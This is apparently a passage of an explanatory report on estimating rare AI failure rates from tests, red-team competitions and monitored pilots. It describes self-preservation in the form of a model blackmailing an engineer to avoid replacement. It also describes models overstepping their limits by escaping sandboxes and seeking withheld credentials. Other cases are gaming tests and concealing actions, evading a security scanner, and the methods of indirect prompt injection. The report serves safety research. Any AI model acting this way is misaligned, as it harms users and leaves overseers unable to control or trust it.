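A usage distribution measured in spring may be out of date by autumn. Williams and colleagues list several causes: new applications, world events, new third-party tools, seasonal habits, and privacy changes that affect which conversations the developer can study. They also found that, for the typical category of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of the weekly variation. Even so, a two-week pilot could easily fall in an unusual period.

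In WildChat, prompts written further apart in time differed more. Seegmiller and Preum compared a model trained on the first few months of data with one whose training data also included the later months. On later prompts, the first model lost 53% of the comparisons and won about 30%. The overlap score between earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54, compared with 0.05 between places. This suggests that who the users are matters more than when they write, at least over a year.

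Changes in user traffic may be manageable over short periods. Williams and colleagues estimate that differences in traffic between two successive GPT-5 models would have made their forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most, but they warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in what a model can do. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. The model appeared safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of its tendencies, but Anthropic considers it riskier, mainly because of its greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible. Records of how people used the older model could not have included those uses.

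### Reweighting testers' results

A developer that knows how testers' and users' inputs differ can correct for the difference. Sort all sessions into situations. Write U(s) for the share of users' sessions in situation s, T(s) for the share of testers' sessions, and f(s) for the failure rate within that situation. The testers' overall rate is the sum of T(s) · f(s). Multiplying each term by U(s)/T(s) replaces the testers' mix with the users':

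user rate = Σ T(s) · [U(s)/T(s)] · f(s) = Σ U(s) · f(s), summed over all situations s.

In practice, the developer gives each observed failure the weight U(s)/T(s), adds up the weights and divides by the number of test sessions.

Suppose a model fails in 20% of sessions in one dangerous situation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 uses, and in one in a million sessions elsewhere. The users' failure rate is

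0.00001 × 0.2 + 0.99999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. Two thirds of all failures come from a situation that hardly anybody meets. A red team that spends half its time there will see a failure rate of 10%, which is more than 30,000 times the users' rate.

If the red team runs 1,000 sessions and stages 500 of them in the dangerous situation, it can expect about 100 failures in those 500. Each failure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the corrected estimate is 2 in a million. This misses the other 1 in a million, which comes from the rest of use, where the remaining 500 sessions will almost certainly be clean. By the rule of three, the red team can conclude from those clean sessions only that the rate elsewhere is below 6 in 1,000, so it has a good estimate only for the dangerous situation.

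By contrast, a pilot of 10,000 sessions drawn from real use has a 90% chance of never entering the dangerous situation and a 97% chance of producing no failure of any kind.

The formula fails when testers never enter a situation that users do. T(s) is then zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no test results to reweight. If the developer knows how common the situation is, it can assume that every such session fails, which in the example gives an upper limit of 11 in a million. If the developer doesn't know that the situation exists, its tests put no limit on the users' failure rate. Kaur proves this with an extreme case, in which the failure occurs only in situations that make up nearly all of real use and almost none of the test. A test of any size can then find no failures.

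Mistakes in the weights also matter. If the dangerous situation makes up 1 in 10,000 uses at one company, that company's failure rate is 21 in a million, seven times the average. Estimating U(s) for a situation this rare takes a large sample of real traffic. Still, counting how often a situation occurs is easier than waiting for failures, and the developer can do it with logs from an older model.

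Finally, the formula assumes that f(s) is the same for testers and users. Testers may stage a situation in a few standard ways, while users get into it in hundreds of others. Sorting sessions into narrower situations reduces this error but leaves fewer test sessions for each one. It does not help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### When the model can tell that it is in a test

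Williams and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by collecting transcripts of the model in real ChatGPT conversations, deployment simulations and traditional tests. They gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

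Other monitors read the model's chain of thought. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another looked for metagaming, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The second category is broader because a model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even in real use and even if no monitor exists.

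| Source of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Detector's label was "evaluation" | Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
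| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (technical questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal the developer doesn't want, and reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designer didn't intend.

The detector's figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to, but not that it was thinking about tests while it worked. The detector relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its apparent mistakes on real conversations involved school assignments or users who were informally testing the model.

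The figures for scheming also depend heavily on one scenario, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 43.68% of those transcripts, which accounts for nearly all of the 26.80% average. In eight of the other 14 scenarios, it never wrote this. A task about a safety evaluation probably prompts the model to think about being evaluated, so the average overstates how often other scheming tests do.

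A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activations into ordinary language. After removing test scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic estimates that the model considered that it might be in a test, without mentioning this, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.

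As with failure rates, the figure depends on the unit counted. Only 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, and another 9.4% were unclear, but most complete investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness. Anthropic also applied the tool to 465 transcripts from real internal coding work and found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. It says the rate in real use could be higher when the stakes are higher.

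All these comparisons are hard to interpret because the tests stage threats, temptations and emergencies, while the real conversations are mostly routine. A model that found evidence of fraud in a real inbox might also suspect a test. Some of the gap may therefore come from how unusual the situations are rather than from unrealistic tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to separate the effect of the test environment from the effect of the task. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an AISI test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI took real tasks from its own use of Anthropic's coding agent and ran them in this environment. Three Claude models could not reliably tell the results from the original sessions, which suggests that the environment itself contained few signs of a test. However, the models could still reliably distinguish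 AISI's alignment tests in the same environment from harmless real work, because more realistic files and tools can't hide a suspicious task.

Evaluation awareness is also becoming more common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied represent evaluation and deployment differently internally. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure is not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic used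 a different method.

### How much behaviour changes

None of these percentages, not even the 43% for Mythos 5.2, shows whether awareness made a model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. The scenarios involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it does not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

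Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but its levels of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If suppressing awareness makes the model behave as it would in real use, ordinary tests understate some failures modestly and others hardly at all.

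An easier experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence, which said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a correction calculated for one model could be badly wrong for the next version.

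A model that reasons about what a test rewards can reach the wrong conclusion, so awareness of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its capabilities training with the released version. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, this kind of reasoning, called metagaming, fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

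Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar at OpenAI when they matched tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests put agents in front of warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in production, contrary to the usual worry that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted it the opposite way. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had some of the largest gaps between test and production.

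For these six models, the test results would have overstated the failure rate in production. Tests would probably understate Fable 5.2's failure rate if it recognised them without being told, since the added sentence made it cheat less. A developer therefore has to measure the gap for each model and type of failure by comparing test results with real cases, but it may have no real cases of the rarest failures.

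## What do red teams find, and what do their success rates mean?

When a failure is too rare to have appeared in real use so far, a developer's only examples of it usually come from red-teaming. Red teams tend to report their results as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the likelihood of the failure in ordinary use.

### How a search for failures runs

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public red-teaming competitions with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers chose the target behaviours in advance and wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a forbidden outcome. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant has to make it disclose somebody else's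 records.

Almost 2,000 people then attacked 22 models, including some unreleased ones. The platform hid the models' names and showed each reply immediately, so contestants could adjust and try again. Automated judges scored the results, and government experts settled appeals. The contest ended after a month, whether or not contestants had run out of ideas. Part of the $171,800 in prizes went to the people with the most successes, which gave contestants a reason to repeat whatever worked.

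An automated audit follows the same steps, with models in most of the roles. A person describes a rule and a situation in which the model might break it. An auditor model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls, and changes its approach during the conversation. A judge model scores the transcript, and people or another model check the ones it flags. The audit ends after a set number of turns or when the budget runs out. It is practical for developers to repeat this for every new version. But the auditor tries only situations somebody described or it can think of itself, and if the judge fails to recognise some kind of violation, it will miss that kind in every transcript.

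Red-teaming has grown quickly in scale. The red team for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* made about 39,000 attacks in 2022, and the 2025 contestants made about 1.8 million.

### Why searching is faster than waiting

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous situation arises in one session in a million and that the model fails in 2% of those sessions. The overall failure rate is then one in 50 million sessions, and a pilot would need about 150 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A red team that stages the situation every time needs only 149 sessions for the same chance. It needs about a millionth as many only because it doesn't have to wait for the situation to arise.

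Feedback makes the search even faster. A tester who sees signs of hesitation in the model's output can change the situation slightly and try again, which users have no reason to do. If the changes raise the chance of failure from 2% to 20% per attempt, another 14 attempts give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### What the competitions found

Contestants in the spring 2025 competition succeeded more than 62,000 times, and they got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario it faced. They did best with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a log file. These attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. The gap was wider when the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden words, with indirect attacks succeeding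 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. Indirect attacks matter for ordinary users because they can harm someone who asked the agent for nothing improper.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. That figure comes from a selected set of attacks that had already worked in the competition. It shows how quickly an attacker can succeed with a good set of known attacks, but finding those attacks took much longer.

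A successor, held in late 2025, focused on indirect attacks and used a stricter test for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, an assistant sorting a user's email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

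Every model failed at least sometimes, but their failure rates differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants' attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Share of 2,679 selected attacks that succeeded on a rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

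The first row's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is equivalent to about one successful attack in 200 attempts, so hundreds of attempts were enough to find failures in one of the most resistant models of its time.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a newer three-week contest with larger prizes, in which people attack agents inside the software that companies use to run them.

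### What a success proves, and what the rate measures

A red-team success proves that the failure is possible, provided the judge was right. According to Kaur, if a search procedure would wrongly report a failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by 1/ε. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

The judge's accuracy therefore matters a great deal when success rates are low. A judge that wrongly counted one harmless reply in 200 as a successful attack would produce a 0.5% success rate against a model that never failed. In 39 of the later competition's 41 scenarios, a program guarded against such errors by checking whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A model scored the final reply for concealment from 0 to 10. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the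 new data.

Rerunning successful attacks is also worthwhile. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models where those attacks had first succeeded, many failed. On the more resistant models, at least half worked again. A successful attack may therefore have an elicitation probability closer to one half than to one.

The success rate depends on what the organisers count. Participants in the later competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. In the earlier competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the average success rate given in the paper, defined per user session, is 12.7%.

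Kaur found a case that is harder to interpret in Anthropic's published results for Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases of a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual responses. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were bad. In nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

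Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability, which is well defined only once someone has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and in what proportions, and what the attacker knows and may do. They liken comparing rates without checking these things to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

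Attack success rates are often hard to compare because they depend on the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Two papers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model.

The results of the two competitions, for example, are poor evidence that agents became safer between them, though the models may well have improved. In the earlier competition, every model failed in every type of scenario, while in the later one 24 of 37 scenarios produced no successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5. But the later participants had different scenarios, a stricter definition of success and $40,000 in prizes, and they made about 21,000 attempts per model, compared with about 82,000 in the earlier competition. Rates within the earlier competition may not be fully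 comparable either. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when contestants had already learned what worked, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate.

### From success rate to failure rate

An attack success rate doesn't measure how often the conditions for the failure arise in use. For indirect prompt injection, the missing figure is how often an agent reads something that an attacker has tampered with. Suppose one document in a million contains an attack as good as the average attempt in the later competition. Claude Opus 4.5 would then fail on one document in 200 million, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about one in 12 million. If one document in 10,000 contained such an attack, both failure rates would be a hundred times higher. The competition provides no evidence about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

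Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, "rather than real-world attack frequencies", because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Even the upper bound is doubtful, because the average includes many poor attempts by inexperienced people, and a competent attacker would reuse what had worked before. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45% on the selected attacks, all of which had already succeeded against some model, though some had first succeeded against Gemini itself.

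How often situations that could lead to an accidental failure arise, such as an agent deleting the wrong machine, depends mostly on what users do. The frequency of deliberate attacks also depends on their success rate, since criminals will plant more instructions if agents tend to obey them. A developer that measures few attacks today can't assume that the number will stay low after it releases a more vulnerable model.

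### Blackmail in a simulated company

Some red-team scenarios need no attacker. The best-known ones come from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful acts that a model chooses in order to reach its goals or avoid replacement. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the study as a series of stress tests in simulated companies, where the model controlled an email account.

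The blackmail scenario first appeared in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The model could read emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models too. In its main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments.

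These two findings are compatible. A failure that occurs in 96% of runs of one test scenario will almost never occur in real use if that scenario almost never arises. In 2025, few agents had unsupervised control of an email account, and fewer would have come across both a plan to replace them and a secret about the person in charge of that plan. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence if monitoring would have missed them.

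### Do contrived scenarios mislead?

One objection to such tests is that the public mistakes "96%" for a measure of risk. Willison notes that the blackmail result got heavy media coverage, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Claude routinely blackmailed people. The number comes from a fictional scenario in which the testers had arranged the threat, the secret and the lack of other options.

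A deeper objection is that the story itself might produce the behaviour. When an inbox contains one threat and one damaging secret, a capable model may infer what the plot requires and act it out, as it would in fiction. Some evidence supports this. Hsu and Arnesen's six OpenAI models behaved worse in tests than in comparable production cases. In the competition on indirect attacks, success rates were lowest in the coding scenarios, which drew on real software projects and transcripts of real coding sessions (2.5%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for other tools). But the tasks and attacks also differed, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar material in safety training.

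The reply is that developers can't responsibly wait for severe failures to appear by themselves. By the rule of three, showing that blackmail occurs in fewer than one session in 10 million takes 30 million clean sessions, and if the rate is higher, victims will be the ones who discover it. Situations like the staged one are also likely to become more common as companies give agents access to more accounts and let them run for longer. Finding a staged case early gives the developer an example to train against and a way to check whether its monitors would detect the behaviour.

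The reply seems right about whether to run these tests, and the first objection seems right about how to report them. Developers could narrow the disagreement by removing the contrived elements one at a time. Suppose the full scenario arises in one session in 100 million and leads to a harmful act 96% of the time, while a much duller version arises in one session in 10,000 and does so 1% of the time. The dull version would then cause about a hundred times as many failures. A model that behaves well once the scenario is less contrived is much less worrying than one that continues to misbehave at a low rate.

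### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of failures in the company's own tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that the user had authorised and the other on how it reported its own actions.

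The situations that trigger these failures are probably much more common than those that trigger blackmail, because an agent could cause trouble in any long task by exceeding its instructions and misreporting what it did.

OpenAI could make this decision without knowing the failure rate in ordinary use. A developer that puts two models through the same tests with the same judge avoids most of the problems that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The comparison could still mislead if one model recognised the tests more often than the other, or if the tests left out the situations in which the new model was better.

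The decision also depended on the standard OpenAI chose. OpenAI had already strengthened its alignment training and thresholds after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also set a fairly high standard, since OpenAI had found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The same test results might have been good enough a year earlier. Because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI can't check how well the tests would have predicted its behaviour after release.

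### When a red team finds nothing

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked against an open-weight model, Qwen3 VL, but had not transferred to any closed model. A tester who ran all 95 against Claude Opus 4.5 would probably see no failures. The rule of three would then put the success rate of attacks like these below about 3%. Yet participants in the competition that produced these attacks had made Claude Opus 4.5 fail about 60 times using other attacks. The lack of failures in the test would reflect the choice of attacks and would set no upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

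More effort helps red teams find failures, but a contest's total number of attempts can make that effort look larger than it was. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 325 per scenario. Most models in the competition attracted between 130 and 160 participants. If 150 people had divided the attempts evenly, each would have made about two per scenario. Some people tried much harder than others, so the 24 scenarios without a success may include some that nobody attacked seriously. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model until the end, which suggests that a longer contest would have found more.

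Skill and variety are harder to measure than the number of attempts. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. In the largest group of near-identical successful attacks, one person's 63 submissions covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Without that person, the organisers might have missed a weakness that much of the industry shared. Attacks found on strong models also worked better on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model, whereas none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red team that has practised only on weak models may therefore find no successful attacks on a strong one.

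Kaur argues that we should count campaigns, rather than individual attempts, when judging a failed search. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and use nothing from the first. Treating the hundred attempts as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence from finding no misbehaviour.

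A developer also needs to know how often red-teaming finds a failure that is present. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to be capable of the failure. If campaigns expose the failure in the control 30% of the time, one campaign that finds nothing in the new model is weak evidence, because it would miss the failure in an equally flawed model 70% of the time. Nine independent campaigns would all miss it less than 5% of the time. If campaigns succeed against the control 60% of the time, four are enough. According to Kaur, developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

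But the control has to resemble the new model. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well to pass. If the control doesn't recognise tests and the new model does, the developer will overestimate its chance of finding the failure. Even with a perfect control, nine clean campaigns would show only that this kind of search probably can't make the model fail in the way the control does, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

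## What have monitored pilots found that earlier tests missed?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described a new model that got through its tests, went into use inside the company, and then misbehaved in ways the tests had not revealed. These cases are the best public evidence that pilots catch failures other tests miss, but that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### A day of checks on Claude Mythos Preview

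Anthropic used to let employees use a new model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. The company changed this for Claude Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much that Anthropic worried the model might act against the company's interests from inside its systems. For 24 hours, only a small testing group had access to the first deployable version, and other employees could not use it as an agent.

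During that time, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Anthropic ran a larger version of its usual automated audit, including with the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness suppressed. Other checks tested how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how much it could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists red-teamed it to see whether it would steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team also ran a small deployment simulation, replaying a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents while monitors read the results.

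The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. The checks also found that the model sometimes falsely claimed to have carried out steps or knowingly submitted wrong proofs, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. But the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Employees got access on 24 February 2026.

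### What internal use revealed

By the time Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, it had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation job that was no longer useful. The model stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model was preparing technical material for an employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted.

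Several times, the model searched for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. It found some, including ones for messaging services and the company's code repository. Occasionally it kept trying to get round an obstacle despite instructions not to from the software it was running in.

A few cases involved concealment. The model once found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure its edits would not appear in the change history. Another time, it accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It then tried to solve the question independently, reasoning that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate.

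Behavioural testing found one of the incidents on Anthropic's list. A simulated user told a version of the model already in internal use to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

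Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic's offline monitors also gave some indication of how often this behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour of Mythos Preview, mostly in earlier versions | Reported rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | below 0.01% | completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | below 0.01% | completions |
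| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% | completions |
| Putting confidential information on externally accessible web pages | below 0.0002% | completions |
| Breaking a rule knowingly, then trying to conceal it | below 0.001% | interactions |
| Clear cover-ups found by the monitors | below one in a million | transcripts from the coding agent |

A completion is a single output from the model, whereas Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, notes that most transcripts are many actions long. If each session contained 200 completions and no session had more than one failure, a rate just under 0.01% of completions would be nearly 2% of sessions. An employee who ran 20 sessions a day could then see an attempt to get round a restriction every two or three days. A cover-up in fewer than one transcript in a million is much rarer.

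The figures also appear to be observed frequencies, rounded up, rather than statistical upper bounds, so they don't account for chance or for failures that the monitors missed.

The last row gives some idea of how much use Anthropic monitored. Its monitors found at least two clear cover-ups, at a rate below one in a million. If Anthropic calculated that rate by dividing cases by transcripts, there were more than two million transcripts.

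### Why the checks missed it

In a later review, Anthropic gave three reasons why testing in the 24-hour window had missed the most concerning behaviour. First, very long transcripts are hard to fake with its automated auditor, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them would have taken many transcripts. Second, only a few people had access, which limited the variety of settings. Third, the time limit encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

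The first problem alone would probably have been enough for earlier tests to miss the failure. If a failure occurs in one long session in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. If each session lasts eight hours, the team would have to run 100,000 at once to finish within a day.

The replayed prompts came closest to real use, but employees had written them for older models, which they often gave less access and checked on more frequently.

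Anthropic did have some warning from training. A review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, it tried to widen its access after being blocked. Anthropic later disclosed that in February it had discarded three days of the model's training because of signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

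The company knew of loosely similar behaviour before it deployed the model, but it couldn't tell how that behaviour would carry over to real use. Internal use showed how serious the problem could be when the model had access to real credentials and other people's work.

### The outside pilot that found nothing serious

Anthropic also shared the model with a few outside partners and says that this small pilot produced no reports of serious incidents. That would have been likely even if the model behaved no better outside the company than inside it. If the partners ran 10,000 sessions in total, and the model covered up a forbidden action in one session in a million, the pilot had only about a 1% chance of including a case. Even at a rate of one session in 10,000, the chance that the pilot included no cases would have been more than a third.

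The partners could also have missed a case that did occur. Anthropic monitors most of the work that agents do inside the company. Outside the company, it often learns of strange behaviour from users' ratings, emails and social media posts, and users are unlikely to report a cover-up they haven't noticed.

Small outside pilots are better at finding common failures that users can see. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, outside testers reported that the model made overconfident claims and then retracted them, fabricated data, and sometimes did less than they had asked. Employees reported some of the same problems, and none was entirely new compared with earlier models.

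### The model that OpenAI took out of use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave a limited number of employees access to an unreleased model that it had trained to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This one spent an hour finding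 a vulnerability and then submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another incident, the model was supposed to solve a problem and found that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but it tried to retrieve them from the system that scored the submissions. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long session can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence.

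OpenAI calls the speedrun an internal evaluation, so this case isn't clearly either testing or use. But the speedrun measures ability, and the misbehaviour was a surprise.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built adversarial tests from the failures and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. A new monitor follows each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Users can also inspect the model's actions more easily.

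To check the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that its commands were hanging and issued another that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it could run, so the low severity rating fits the damage better than it fits what the model tried to do.

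OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. It gives no figures for incidents, sessions or users, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for either period. The replay can't be used to estimate one, because OpenAI chose situations where the model had already misbehaved. Even in those, the model did not always repeat the misbehaviour, partly because its outputs are random and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect.

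The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for the pause and its candour, but objected that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to break out without removing its motivation to try. thezvi also complained that OpenAI never explains why its earlier safeguards caught the problem only after the fact, or how the new ones will catch behaviour that nobody has anticipated. The second complaint seems right, since replaying known incidents can't show how the safeguards would handle unanticipated behaviour. The first is harder to assess, because OpenAI did retrain the model as well as monitor it. OpenAI has not published the number of attempts per session before and after the pause, which would show how much the training helped.

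### Obstacles and long conversations

Both models tended to misbehave when something kept them from finishing a task. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or bug prevented it from finishing. For instance, when the classifier that vetted its commands stopped working, the model sometimes tried to disguise the commands, but failed.

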